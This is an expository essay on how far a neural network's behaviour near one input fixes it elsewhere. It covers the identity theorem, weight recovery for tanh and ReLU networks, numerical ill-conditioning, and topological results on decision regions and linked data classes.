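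By the identity theorem, two analytic functions on the same connected domain agree everywhere if they agree throughout some neighbourhood, however small. Suppose f and g are analytic between 0 and 10 and agree from 2.9 to 3.1, and let d = f − g. If d is not zero everywhere to the right of 3, let c be the point where it first stops being zero. Then d and all its derivatives are zero just to the left of c. They are continuous, so they are also zero at c, and every coefficient in the Taylor series of d at c is zero. But d equals that series for a little way past c, so d is zero there too, which contradicts the choice of c. So d is zero everywhere to the right of 3. The same argument works to the left of 3, and along any path inside the domain when the functions have many inputs.

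The germ of a function at a point is its exact behaviour on an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of that point. For analytic functions on a connected domain, one germ determines the whole function. With one input, even the values at 3.1, 3.01, 3.001 and so on are enough. With two inputs, a sequence of points may not be enough. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ agrees with the zero function at every point of the line x₂ = 0 but nowhere else.

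An analytic function therefore cannot equal x near 3 and have a spike at 7. The function x + 5·exp(−(100(x − 7))²) comes close, but its exponential term is never zero. At x = 3 that term is about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁹⁴⁸⁷.

### Which networks are analytic

Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, and so are quotients wherever the denominator is not zero. A network is therefore analytic if each of its operations is. Tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, is analytic. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) also lists the sigmoid, softplus (a rounded version of ReLU), GELU and SiLU (also called Swish) as analytic.

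Softmax, which turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1, is analytic because it divides one exponential by a sum of exponentials, and that sum is never zero. Normalisation divides by a square root, which is analytic as long as the quantity under the root is positive. Programmers usually add a small positive constant to that quantity to keep it positive.

A language model such as Llama 3 uses only analytic operations, so for texts of a given length its output is an analytic function of the embeddings. Exact knowledge of its behaviour in any neighbourhood of one eight-token text, however small, would therefore determine its output for every other eight-token text. This follows from the identity theorem, which applies because the function is also defined on the vectors between the texts' embeddings. The result does not extend to nine-token texts, because their embeddings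 form a separate domain. Golden's detached matrices provide far less information than exact knowledge of a neighbourhood, because each one reproduces the output only at a single point.

Mixture-of-experts models are an exception, because they send each token to a few selected subnetworks and their output can jump where the selection changes. Strictly speaking, no computer program is analytic either, because computers round numbers.

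ReLU networks, by contrast, are not fixed by their behaviour near one point. Given any ReLU network and any of its linear regions, we can add a piecewise linear bump somewhere outside that region and get another ReLU network with the same formula inside it. Because the networks are continuous, the formula also determines their values on the region's border, but not beyond it.

### Recovering the weights of tanh networks

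An inspector may also know the architecture, meaning the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. This leaves only finitely many unknowns, the weights and added constants, which are together called parameters. Researchers call the network identifiable if its outputs determine these parameters.

A network's outputs can never determine its parameters completely. Renumbering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged. So does reversing the signs of a tanh neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights, because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). A layer of three tanh neurons therefore has 2³ × 3! = 48 equivalent settings.

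Sussmann proved in 1992 that if a network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons is irreducible, every network of the same size with the same outputs can be obtained from it by reordering neurons or flipping the sign of a neuron's bias and all its weights. A network is irreducible if no neuron is idle or constant and no two neurons are copies of each other up to sign. Fefferman extended the result to any number of layers in 1994, in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*. He also showed that two networks with the same outputs must have the same number of layers and neurons.

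Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, sketch the proof for a network with one input t. They extend the output to complex values of t, which form a plane, and look for poles, the points where a function goes to infinity. The network's activation function is tanh(x/2), which has poles at ±πi, ±3πi, ±5πi and so on. A first-layer neuron that computes tanh((wt + θ)/2) therefore has poles along the vertical line through −θ/w, spaced 2π/|w| apart. If the line passes through 3 and the spacing is π, then either w = 2 and θ = −6, or w = −2 and θ = 6.

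Near one of these poles, the first-layer neuron's output is enormous, so a second-layer neuron that receives it has infinitely many poles piling up around the first-layer pole. Poles of the third layer pile up around those of the second in the same way. To count the layers, Fefferman and Markel keep only the points where other singularities pile up, and repeat this until no points are left. The number of rounds equals the number of layers.

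Fefferman's theorem requires every weight to be nonzero, and the constants in a layer to be nonzero and to differ in absolute value. The ratio of two weights leaving the same neuron must also not be a fraction with a small denominator. Otherwise, rows of poles could merge. For example, the set of all integers could come from one row or from two, one of odd numbers and one of even numbers. Almost all parameter settings meet these conditions, but Fefferman and Markel wanted to find the minimal conditions.

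Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, answered this for tanh and a class of similar functions. For fully connected layers, their conditions reduce to Sussmann's kind of irreducibility. They also show how other activation functions can have many more equivalents. The clipped ReLU, ρ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), satisfies

ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1),

so we can replace one neuron with two, then replace one of those with two more, and continue forever without changing the function. Vlačić and Bölcskei assume that the function is known on its entire domain, and they give no procedure for finding the weights.

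By the identity theorem, two tanh networks that agree throughout one neighbourhood agree everywhere. Grohs and Trödler show that agreement at finitely many points is enough if the networks share an architecture. For an architecture with P parameters, almost any 2P + 1 points in any open set will do, provided the outputs there are exactly the same. A network with one input, three hidden neurons and one output has 10 parameters, so 21 exact values determine its function, even if all 21 inputs lie between 2.9 and 3.1.

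The number 2P + 1 comes from counting dimensions. A pair of networks has 2P parameters. Some pairs differ but still agree at every point tested so far. Each additional typical point lowers the dimension of the set of such pairs by one, and none remain after 2P + 1 points. The argument also works for networks with other analytic activations.

### Reading a ReLU network's weights from its creases

Renumbering the neurons of a ReLU network still leaves its function unchanged, but the sign reversal no longer works. Instead, we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. In model B, 5ReLU(100x − 699) equals 500ReLU(x − 6.99), so we cannot determine from the outputs which version the network contains.

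Rolnick and Kording, in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, recover the remaining information from the creases. For a first-layer neuron, the crease is flat, and its position gives the neuron's weights up to a factor. The crease of a later neuron bends wherever it crosses the crease of an earlier one, and the angle of the bend reveals the weight between them. Suppose a second-layer neuron receives

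2ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1.

It switches where this sum is zero. For negative x₁, this crease is the horizontal line x₂ = 1. At x₁ = 0, the first neuron switches on and the crease turns downwards with slope −2, which shows that the first connection is twice as strong as the second. At x₂ = 0, the second neuron switches off and the crease becomes the vertical line x₁ = ½.

Rolnick and Kording prove that the creases determine the architecture and all hidden-layer weights, up to renumbering and scaling, for almost all networks that meet two conditions. Each linear region must have a different formula from its neighbours, and the creases of any two connected neurons must cross. Their algorithm uses only the network's outputs. It searches along long lines for points where the slope changes, fits a plane to the crease at each point, and checks whether the crease still follows that plane far away.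 If so, it belongs to the first layer. The algorithm then follows the bent creases to find later layers. In experiments, it recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

All this requires examining creases across the input space. A tanh network can be determined from its behaviour in any neighbourhood, but a ReLU network's weights can each be recovered only where the relevant creases cross. Grohs and Trödler cite a proof that no finite set of test inputs chosen in advance can distinguish all irreducible ReLU networks with one hidden layer, since a narrow enough spike like model B's always fits between the inputs.

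Phuong and Lampert proved that identifiable parameters exist for architectures in which no layer is wider than the one before it. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, proved the same for architectures whose layers are all at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved it for every architecture whose input and hidden layers have at least two units each. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which two networks that agree on a limited domain, rather than on all inputs, must have equivalent parameters.

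"Most" in Grillo and Montúfar's title refers to architectures. For each of these, they find an open set of identifiable parameters, which might be a small part of the parameter space. Grigsby and colleagues point out that settings with additional equivalents, which they call hidden symmetries, also take up a positive share of that space. In their experiments with random weights, the probability of having no hidden symmetries appeared to fall towards 0 as networks got deeper and to rise towards 1 as the layers and the input got wider together.

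The simplest hidden symmetry comes from a neuron that never switches on. A second-layer neuron receives only nonnegative numbers from the first layer, so if its weights and constant are all negative, we can change them slightly without any effect. Two neurons that are never on together can also hide the weight between them. Take the second-layer neuron

v = ReLU(4 − ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(x − 5)).

For x up to 5, the last term is zero, so w makes no difference. For larger x, the sum inside v is negative for every w ≥ 0, so v is zero. Somebody who knew the network's output at every input therefore could not tell whether w was 0 or 1,000.

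Removing all unnecessary neurons does not always eliminate such redundancy. Grillo and Montúfar construct networks whose weights can vary continuously, beyond mere scaling, without changing the function they compute, even though no smaller version computes that function. Such hidden symmetries do not affect predictions about outputs, but they limit how much can be inferred from those outputs about the mechanism inside.

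### Why exact determination gives little in practice

The results for analytic functions assume exact values, and a computer has none to offer. Take

f(x) = x + sigmoid(10(x − 7)),

which is close to x well below 7 and close to x + 1 well above it. The sigmoid term is about 9 × 10⁻²⁷ at x = 1 and even smaller to the left, but 0.993 at x = 7.5. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. Between 0.1 and 1, neighbouring double-precision numbers are at least 10⁻¹⁷ apart, so rounding removes the sigmoid term completely. An inspector who records a million values in this interval will find that they fit f(x) = x perfectly, and will predict 7.5 at x = 7.5 when the correct output is about 8.49. By the identity theorem the exact values would have given the right answer, but the difference begins around the 26th decimal place.

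Using higher derivatives instead of values also soon becomes impractical, since determining a germ requires derivatives of every order. For a single embedding with 3,072 entries, as in Llama 3.2 3B, each output has about 4.7 million different second derivatives and 4.8 billion third derivatives.

Analytic continuation means extending an analytic function beyond the region where it is known. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves that without further assumptions, values known with any error, however small, place no bound on the function elsewhere. For example, 10⁻¹⁶·x¹⁰⁰ is at most 10⁻¹⁶ between −1 and 1, but about 10¹⁴ at x = 2. If a model's outputs were around 1 on that interval, adding this term would be undetectable in double-precision data from there.

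Matters improve if the inspector knows a limit on the function's size throughout some region of the complex plane. Trefethen considers functions with absolute value at most ½. If two of them differ by at most ε where the data are, then at another point z they differ by at most

ε^α(z), with α(z) between 0 and 1.

In terms of digits, d correct digits in the data leave α(z)·d correct digits at z. How fast α falls depends on the shape of the region. If the data cover a disk of radius 1 and the bound holds in a disk of radius R, then

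α(z) = 1 − log|z| / log R.

For R = 100, data accurate to 16 digits determine the function to 8 digits at distance 10 from the centre. The bound on the large disk makes the later terms of the Taylor series tiny, so a short series approximates the function well.

A long channel is much worse. Suppose the data lie across one end of a straight strip of half-width 1, and the bound holds only inside the strip. At distance x from that end, α is about (4/π)·exp(−πx/2), so 16 correct digits fall to one by x = 1.9. At x = 2π, the number of digits has fallen by a factor of about 15,000, so getting 3 digits there requires starting with about 45,000. Over the same distance, the textbook method of chaining overlapping Taylor series along the channel reduces the number of digits by a factor of about 26 million.

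The sigmoid example shows why steep steps are hard to detect from far away. Its nearest poles are at 7 ± 0.31i, so a channel that passes between them has a half-width of at most 0.31. In a channel that narrow, 16 digits of accuracy fall to one within a distance of about 0.6. Doubling the steepness would halve that distance.

Trefethen adds that assuming only a bounded channel is often too pessimistic. Many functions in applications are analytic everywhere except at certain poles and branch points, so approximating them by ratios of polynomials can work well. This approach seems promising for a tanh network with one hidden layer, whose singularities are all isolated poles, but less so for deeper networks, where the poles accumulate as Fefferman and Markel describe. An inspector who has the weights doesn't need any of these methods.

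### What a known architecture restores

Bounds alone never make the error elsewhere proportional to the error in the data, except in trivial cases. Knowing the architecture can. Grohs and Trödler consider tanh networks whose parameters lie in a bounded set that stays away from the reducible cases. Suppose the data contain errors of at most ε, and the inspector finds a network in this set that fits them to within η. Then its error anywhere on a bounded domain is at most

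(ε + η)/δ,

where δ is a positive number that depends on the parameter set and the test points. The theorem gives no useful minimum for δ. In the family x + a·sigmoid(10(x − 7)), only the height a of the step is unknown, but changing a by 1 changes the values at x ≤ 1 by less than 10⁻²⁶ and the output at 7.5 by almost 1. So 1/δ is at least about 10²⁶ for data from that interval. If the 10 becomes a 1, the sigmoid term at x = 1 is 0.0025, and 1/δ falls to about 400. A strict limit on the weights is therefore much more useful here than the architecture alone.

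Rounding also removes the guarantee that 2P + 1 values are enough. Grohs and Trödler showed earlier that, for tanh networks with rounded outputs, the worst-case average error can shrink no faster than 1/m, where m is the number of samples. Under their assumptions, this limit can hold until m reaches a number that grows exponentially with depth.

Finally, the inspector has to find the right parameters. Grohs and Trödler prove that gradient descent, the standard training method, converges to them given exact data and a close enough starting point. They do not show how to find such a starting point.

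The table compares the classes, assuming a connected domain throughout.

| Class of function | What the inspector knows | Is the whole function fixed? | Is recovery stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | All derivatives at one point, or exact values in a neighbourhood | No | Recovery is impossible |
| Analytic | Exact values in a neighbourhood | Yes | No, any error leaves other values without a bound |
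| Analytic, with a known bound on its size | Values in a neighbourhood to d digits | Approximately, to fewer than d digits | Reasonably in a large disk, very poor along a narrow channel |
| Tanh network with P parameters | Exact values at almost any 2P + 1 points in a neighbourhood | Yes | Yes for suitably bounded parameters, but errors can grow by a factor of 10²⁶ or more |
| ReLU network | The exact formula in one linear region | No | Recovery is impossible |
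| ReLU network whose connected neurons have crossing creases | All outputs and creases across the domain | Yes, and almost always the weights up to renumbering and scaling | No general guarantee, though an algorithm recovered some layers of small networks |

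## What geometry and topology show about local and global structure

Exact knowledge of an analytic function in a small neighbourhood determines it everywhere, but the same knowledge of a ReLU network leaves its behaviour elsewhere almost entirely undetermined. Geometers similarly ask how far a space's exact structure near each point determines its overall shape. Only some of their answers carry over to learned models, because a model's input space usually has a much simpler shape than the spaces for which this question is hard.

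### How little there is to see near one point

An n-dimensional manifold is a space that looks like ordinary n-dimensional space near every point. The Earth's surface is a two-dimensional example. A chart matches each point in a region of the manifold with a point in ordinary n-dimensional space, as a page of an atlas matches places with points on a flat sheet. *A Differential Topological View of Challenges in Learning with Feedforward Neural Networks* (Shen, 2018) calls a manifold smooth if converting from one chart to another is always smooth.

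A diffeomorphism is a smooth map between two manifolds that has a smooth inverse. The surface of an egg is diffeomorphic to a sphere, but the surface of a doughnut (a torus) is not. A homeomorphism only has to be continuous in both directions, so it can also map a sphere onto the surface of a cube, which has edges and corners.

Curvature describes how distances on a surface differ from those on a flat plane. On a plane, a circle with a radius of 1,000 km has a circumference of 6,283 km. On the Earth, the circumference is only about 6,257 km, because a sphere has positive curvature. On a saddle, which has negative curvature, it would be longer than 6,283 km. A surveyor can measure curvature within a small region. But diffeomorphisms can change curvature by stretching distances, and differential topology studies only what diffeomorphisms leave unchanged. In that subject, all n-dimensional manifolds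 look the same near every point.

Smooth maps between manifolds also have little local structure. The rank of a map at a point is the rank of its Jacobian there, which is the number of independent directions in which the output can move when the input moves slightly. By the constant-rank theorem, if a map has rank r throughout a neighbourhood of a point, we can choose local coordinates for the inputs and outputs in which the map keeps the first r coordinates and sets any others to zero. For example, f(x, y) = x² + y² has rank 1 everywhere except at the origin. If we use polar coordinates for the input and the square root of the output as the output coordinate, f returns the distance from the origin and ignores the angle. Near (3, 4), f therefore differs from g(x, y) = x only in the choice of coordinates.

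Describing a network's layers without relying on a particular coordinate system discards everything in a layer's Jacobian except its rank. Changing coordinates before and after a layer multiplies its Jacobian on both sides by invertible matrices, which can turn it into any other matrix of the same size and rank. For a 512-by-512 Jacobian, this reduces 262,144 numbers to one whole number from 0 to 512. The loss is a problem for anyone who wants a coordinate-free description, which is a reasonable goal because any reversible transformation of a layer's activations preserves the information in them.

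Even the rank can be misleading, because a layer that shrinks one direction by a factor of a million has full rank, just like a layer that changes nothing. Describing the shrinking layer as having approximately lower rank would be more useful, but that description depends on how we measure sizes, and therefore on the coordinates.

Models A and B both have rank 1 wherever they have a derivative, but they differ when compared across more than a single point. Model A gives the output 9 for one input, while model B gives it for three, two of them on the sides of the spike. No reversible change of coordinates can turn three inputs into one. A level set is the set of inputs that share an output, and its shape is a property of the whole model that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

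Allowing any change of coordinates also discards facts that people usually want. The functions x and 100x count as the same, although their largest outputs for inputs between 0 and 10 are 10 and 1,000. Sparsity becomes meaningless, because any layer is sparse in some coordinates. But some coordinates are special in a ReLU network, because ReLU acts on each number separately. The only linear coordinate changes compatible with ReLU are reordering the coordinates and rescaling them by positive factors.

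### Shapes that agree near every point

Rolling a sheet of paper into a cylinder doesn't stretch it, so the surveyor would still find zero curvature everywhere. If the cylinder is 1 metre around, all measurements within 20 cm of any point agree with those on a plane. But an ant that walks straight round the cylinder returns to its starting point after 1 metre, which never happens on a plane.

A flat torus works like the screen of an old video game, where anything that leaves on the right reappears on the left, and anything that leaves at the top reappears at the bottom. Like a plane or a cylinder, it is flat at every point, but it has finite area and no edge. Exact local measurements therefore cannot distinguish the three surfaces.

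In three dimensions, spaces can have much more in common and still differ. The unit 3-sphere consists of all pairs of complex numbers (z₁, z₂) with |z₁|² + |z₂|² = 1. Let ω = exp(2πi/7), so that multiplying a complex number by ω rotates it by a seventh of a turn. Two so-called lens spaces come from treating certain points of the 3-sphere as one:

L(7,1) identifies (z₁, z₂) with (ωz₁, ωz₂),

L(7,2) identifies (z₁, z₂) with (ωz₁, ω²z₂).

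Both rules rotate the sphere without changing any distances, so every small ball in either space is an exact copy of a ball in the 3-sphere. The two spaces also have the same holes, and both contain loops that shrink to a point only after seven repetitions. They are even homotopy equivalent, which means that there are continuous maps from each space to the other whose composition, in either order, can be continuously deformed into the identity map. But work that Kurt Reidemeister began in 1935 shows that they are not homeomorphic.

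A traveller who stayed within 0.2 of their starting point could not tell these two spaces apart, but one who went far enough could. From every point of L(7,1), the shortest loop that cannot shrink to a point has length 2π/7, or about 0.90. In L(7,2), that length ranges from about 0.90 to 1.49, depending on the starting point.

### Locally invertible maps

A map can also behave well near every point and fail as a whole. Take

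F(x, y) = (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y).

The determinant of F's Jacobian is e²ˣ, which is never zero, so F is invertible near every input by the inverse function theorem. But adding 2π to y does not change the output, so (0, 0), (0, 2π) and (0, 4π) all give (1, 0). Two different inputs with the same output are always at least 2π apart, so F is invertible on every disk of radius 3, and checking each disk separately would not reveal the repeated outputs.

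By Hadamard's theorem, a smooth map from n-dimensional space to itself has a smooth inverse on the whole space if its Jacobian is invertible everywhere and the map is also proper, meaning that the output goes to infinity whenever the input does. F is not proper, because its output approaches (0, 0) as x goes to minus infinity. Properness depends on how a map behaves far away in every direction, so examining a bounded region cannot establish it.

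Shen applies similar ideas to networks with smooth, increasing activation functions, full-rank weight matrices and layers that never get narrower. Shen infers that such a network is an embedding, which places a faithful copy of the data manifold in the output space, from the fact that it is proper and its Jacobian has full rank. But these two properties don't guarantee an embedding when the output space has more dimensions than the manifold. For example, a point moving round a circle can be mapped to a point that traces a figure eight in the plane without ever stopping. This map has both properties, but it sends two points of the circle to the crossing.

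The network must also never give two different inputs the same output. This holds if every layer is at least as wide as the one before it, counting the input as a layer, because then neither the weight matrix nor the activation function can merge two points. This property concerns each layer over its whole domain, so we could not infer it from the Jacobians alone.

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) uses related tools to prove that a common building block of language models can produce every output vector, given a suitable input. The block adds a function of the normalised input to the input.

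### Local quantities that add up

Some local measurements do determine a global property, provided that someone adds them up over the whole space. The Gauss–Bonnet theorem says that for a closed surface,

∫ K dA = 2πχ,

where K is the curvature, dA is a small piece of area, and χ is the Euler characteristic. To find χ, we divide the surface into polygons and calculate vertices minus edges plus faces. The surface of a cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and so does any other division of a sphere. A square with its opposite edges joined is a torus with one vertex, two edges and one face, so χ = 0.

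A sphere of radius R has curvature 1/R² and area 4πR², so its total curvature is 4π, as the theorem requires. Denting the sphere changes its curvature in many places but leaves the total at 4π. On an ordinary doughnut-shaped torus, the positive curvature of the outer half adds up to 4π and the negative curvature of the inner half adds up to −4π, so the total is 0.

Knowing the curvature everywhere on a connected closed surface is therefore enough to calculate its Euler characteristic, χ. But χ = 0 doesn't identify the surface as a torus, because the Klein bottle, which is one-sided, also has χ = 0. The Euler characteristic and the number of sides together determine the surface up to diffeomorphism.

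The curvature must be known everywhere on the surface. Adding a handle to a sphere turns it into a torus and lowers the total curvature by 4π, however small the handle is. Someone who surveyed all but a millionth of the surface could therefore mistake a torus for a sphere, just as skipping the narrow gap around 7 would give the wrong maximum for model B.

The Poincaré–Hopf theorem gives the same number from a few points. Suppose wind blows along a closed surface and the air is still only at isolated points. The index of a still point is the number of full turns the wind direction makes as we walk once around it. The index is 1 where the wind blows outwards or inwards on every side, and −1 at a saddle, where air arrives from two opposite sides and leaves on the other two. The indices add up to χ. On a sphere, wind that blows from the north pole to the south pole has two still points, each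 with index 1, so χ = 2. On a torus, wind can blow everywhere, so there are no indices to add and χ = 0.

Morse theory does the same with critical points, where a function's gradient is zero. If the function curves up or down along every principal direction at such a point, the point's index is the number of those directions in which it curves down. On a torus standing on its edge, the height function has a lowest point of index 0, two saddles of index 1 (at the bottom and top of the hole) and a highest point of index 2. The number of points with even index minus the number with odd index is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, the Euler characteristic again. On a sphere, height has only a lowest and a highest critical point, which give 1 + 1 = 2.

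Betti numbers describe a space in more detail than the Euler characteristic does. β₀ counts the connected pieces of the space, β₁ counts the independent loops that surround a hole, and β₂ counts the enclosed cavities. A sphere has Betti numbers (1, 0, 1) and a torus has (1, 2, 1). *Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) cites a classical result that a function of this kind has at least as many critical points as the sum of the space's Betti numbers, so on a torus it has at least four.

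The second derivatives of a function at just four points give the Euler characteristic of the torus, but only if the function has no other critical points, which is a condition on every other point of the torus.

### Identical pieces and different wholes

Morse theory also describes how to build a space from pieces, one for each critical point. Every lens space has a suitable height function with exactly one critical point of each index from 0 to 3, so the alternating count is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. The point of index 0 gives a solid ball, and the point of index 1 adds a handle that turns the ball into a solid doughnut. The point of index 2 attaches a thickened disk along a closed curve on the doughnut's surface. The point of index 3 fills in what remains with another ball.

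The curve goes round the doughnut seven times the long way for both L(7,1) and L(7,2), but it goes round the short way once for L(7,1) and twice for L(7,2). The pieces are the same in both cases, and so are the critical points in suitable local coordinates. The attaching maps, which specify where the edge of each new piece goes, are different.

In 1956, John Milnor constructed seven-dimensional manifolds that are homeomorphic but not diffeomorphic to the ordinary 7-sphere. Each of these exotic spheres consists of two ordinary seven-dimensional balls joined along their boundaries, and has a height function whose only critical points are a minimum and a maximum. Milnor and Michel Kervaire later showed that there are 28 smooth versions of the 7-sphere, counting mirror images separately. These versions differ only in how the boundaries of the two balls fit together.

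### Whether models have the same problem

The input space of a learned model usually has no holes. All images with pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1 form a cube, and the embeddings of eight-token texts lie in an ordinary vector space. A trained model is also a single given function whose local formulas come with the coordinates of their regions, so they can be put together in only one way.

This seriously limits the analogy. Someone trying to identify a lens space may have every piece and still need to know how the pieces fit together, whereas an inspector of model B knows exactly where each piece belongs but may not have found the one with the spike. Lens spaces therefore do not show that a complete list of a network's local formulas would leave its global behaviour undetermined. Such a list, together with the region where each formula applies, would determine that behaviour.

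Holes and tangles can still appear elsewhere, such as in the set of inputs that receive a certain label, in the inputs of a data set, or in the activations those inputs produce inside the network. Explanations that each cover only some of the inputs can also be hard to join, because they may disagree where they overlap.

### The shape of decision regions

A decision region is the set of inputs to which a classifier gives a certain label. If we label an input "high" when the output exceeds 9, model A's "high" region is a single interval from 9 to 10. Model B's region also includes a tiny interval around 7, so its β₀, the number of connected pieces, is 2 instead of 1. Someone who knew model B only near 9.5 could not tell that the second piece exists.

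A network's design can limit the number of separate pieces in the region where its score is at least zero. *On the Topology of Neural Network Superlevel Sets* (2026) proves upper bounds on that region's Betti numbers, which include the number of pieces. With one input, the pieces are intervals. A continuous score can change sign only at a zero, so a limit on the number of zeros also limits the number of intervals. An inspector who had found as many pieces as the bound allows could stop searching for more, but the bound doesn't give their locations.

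Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for holes in the decision regions of real networks. Fawzi and colleagues had already shown that a path within a region could often join two images with the same label. Swaminathan and Akgün joined four images with the same label into a loop inside the region, then tried to fill the loop with a surface that also stayed inside. They covered the surface with small four-sided patches, subdivided patches that contained a wrong label, and moved new corners with a wrong label back into the region.

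They tested 1,000 loops in each of six classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and filled all 6,000. The average number of patches ranged from about 4,500 to 24,000, depending on the network. In smaller networks trained on another data set, they filled all 2,000 loops. They filled only 877 of 1,520 loops in untrained networks, whose scores they had adjusted to keep them from giving nearly every image the same label. In an artificial region with a known hole, the method correctly failed to fill loops around the hole, provided the hole was large enough for the chosen resolution.

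These results suggest that the regions are simply connected, meaning every loop can shrink to a point. Swaminathan and Akgün limit the claim to the resolution they tested because they checked labels only at sampled points of each surface. They also chose the ImageNet images by a fixed rule, not at random.

But even a proof that the regions are simply connected would not rule out the kind of surprise that model B contains. In three or more dimensions, a surface stretched across a loop can be moved around a small bubble of another label, so a decision region with a million such bubbles could still be simply connected. To trap a loop in three dimensions, the excluded set has to be something the loop cannot slip off, such as a rod that runs right across the space or a closed ring that the loop passes through. Swaminathan and Akgün make a related distinction between whether a region is in one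 piece and how close its boundary comes to a particular image.

### Rank and overlap

Naitzat and colleagues studied how the shape of a class of data changes as the data passes through a network's layers. In more than 10,000 experiments, they sampled points from two classes, trained networks to separate them almost perfectly, and estimated the Betti numbers of each class after every layer. Each class nearly always ended up as a single piece without holes. One network with three neurons per layer learned to distinguish five disks from the rest of a square. At layers 2 through 8, the disks formed 5, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1 pieces, respectively.

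Betti numbers fell faster with ReLU than with tanh. A ReLU layer can simplify a shape by moving a complicated part to where all coordinates are negative and collapsing it to one point. A tanh layer with an invertible weight matrix cannot merge distinct points in exact arithmetic, so Naitzat and colleagues attribute the changes they measured in such layers to rounding.

Beshkov and Einevoll (2024), in *A rank decomposition for the topological classification of neural representations*, tried to locate these changes in topology using rank, a local quantity. Within one linear region of a ReLU network, a formula of full rank never sends two inputs to the same output. They concluded that topology can change only in regions where the rank falls below the number of dimensions that the data need. They also computed ranks at 1,000 random inputs in randomly initialised one-layer networks. As the layers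 became wider, the lowest rank rose until it equalled the number of input dimensions, so by this test wide layers should usually preserve topology.

But a network can have full rank in every region and still merge inputs from different regions. The function

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

has slope −1 on the left and 1 on the right, so it has rank 1 on both sides. If the data lie between −2 and −1 and between 1 and 2, they form two pieces. The network folds one piece onto the other, and only one is left.

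*A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (Beshkov, 2026) covers this missing case. It proves that a ReLU network can map different inputs to the same output only when the formula of a region has low rank or the outputs of different regions overlap. If the data occupy a convex part of each region, the overlaps alone determine the Betti numbers of the output, so we don't need the rank, which is the part we can read off locally.

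Finding overlaps means comparing regions that may be far apart. Beshkov takes a data point in one region and solves a linear program to check whether any point in another region has the same output. Gaines and Bi listed 8 million regions before stopping their search, which would give about 32 trillion pairs to compare. To reduce the work, Beshkov considers only regions that contain data and skips pairs that are too far apart. He acknowledges that this can miss overlaps with regions that contain no sampled data. It can also count overlaps with points that lie in a region containing data but could never occur as real data.

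When Beshkov repeated three of the experiments by Naitzat and colleagues, with 7,500 to 8,000 sampled points each, he found that topology changed much more gradually from layer to layer than their method indicated. Their method, persistent homology, connects points that are close together, so it can mistake a curve whose ends nearly touch for a closed loop. Beshkov counts a loop only if the network gives both ends exactly the same output. The two papers describe the original results differently. Beshkov reports that topological complexity fell rapidly in the first layers, while Naitzat and colleagues write that most topological changes occur in the later ones.

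Overlaps can also create holes. Beshkov (2026) proves in *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* that a ReLU network with layer sizes 1, 50 and 20 can produce an output with ten independent loops. A line segment has no loops, and shrinking parts of it only gives a shorter segment or a point, so if the network's input is a segment, all ten loops must come from overlaps.

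### Linked classes

Two interlocking rings look the same near every point as two separate rings. Each is a circle, with the same Betti numbers whether or not they interlock. The linking number measures how often one ring winds through the other. Gauss found a formula for it that adds up a small contribution from every pair of points x and y on the two rings:

link = (1/4π) ∮∮ (x − y) · (dx × dy) / |x − y|³.

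The result is always a whole number. It is 0 for separate rings and 1 or −1 for a simple pair of interlocking ones.

Ren and Lim (2026) prove in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* that a ReLU network with three inputs and three neurons in every layer cannot separate interlocking rings perfectly, no matter how many layers it has. The final layer would have to put a flat plane between the rings, so the earlier layers would have to unlink them. An invertible matrix can only change the sign of the linking number. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so we can slide each coordinate to its new value without making the rings pass through each other. A matrix that isn't invertible flattens the space into at most a plane, where linked rings must cross, and points that merge can never receive different labels later.

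The same proof works for any continuous activation that only ever rises or only ever falls. A fold avoids the obstruction, and a network can make one with a skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output:

|x| = x + 2ReLU(−x).

Attention can also fold the data, and so can activations that fall before they rise, such as GELU. Adding a fourth neuron to each layer also removes the obstruction.

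Ren and Lim trained narrow networks on slightly thickened rings, using 30 random starting points for each depth. Plain ReLU networks never exceeded 92.8% accuracy. In their best runs, networks with GELU reached 100% with 5 to 12 layers, and those with skip connections reached it at every depth from 3 to 8. The plain networks' average accuracy fell from 84% with 3 layers to 50% with 20. The theorem doesn't predict that fall, which Ren and Lim attribute to the difficulty of training deep, narrow networks.

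The evidence from real images is weaker. Ren and Lim reduced the images in CIFAR-10, a ten-class data set, to three dimensions and found that 27 of the 45 pairs of classes were consistently linked. For deer and dogs, which were linked, the best activation that can fold beat the best one that cannot by 1.2 percentage points. The gap was 0.1 points for frogs and ships, which were not linked. Ren and Lim stress that this is only a correlation and that it concerns the three-dimensional projection. The original images have 3,072 dimensions, and two loops can always be separated in four or more dimensions. Two classes could be linked in the full space only if they contained closed shapes whose dimensions add up to 3,071.

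### Small average errors and large worst ones

An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input to a few numbers and reconstruct the input from them. If the data lie on a circle and the network can keep only one number, perfect reconstruction would require a continuous, reversible map from the circle to part of a line, and no such map exists.

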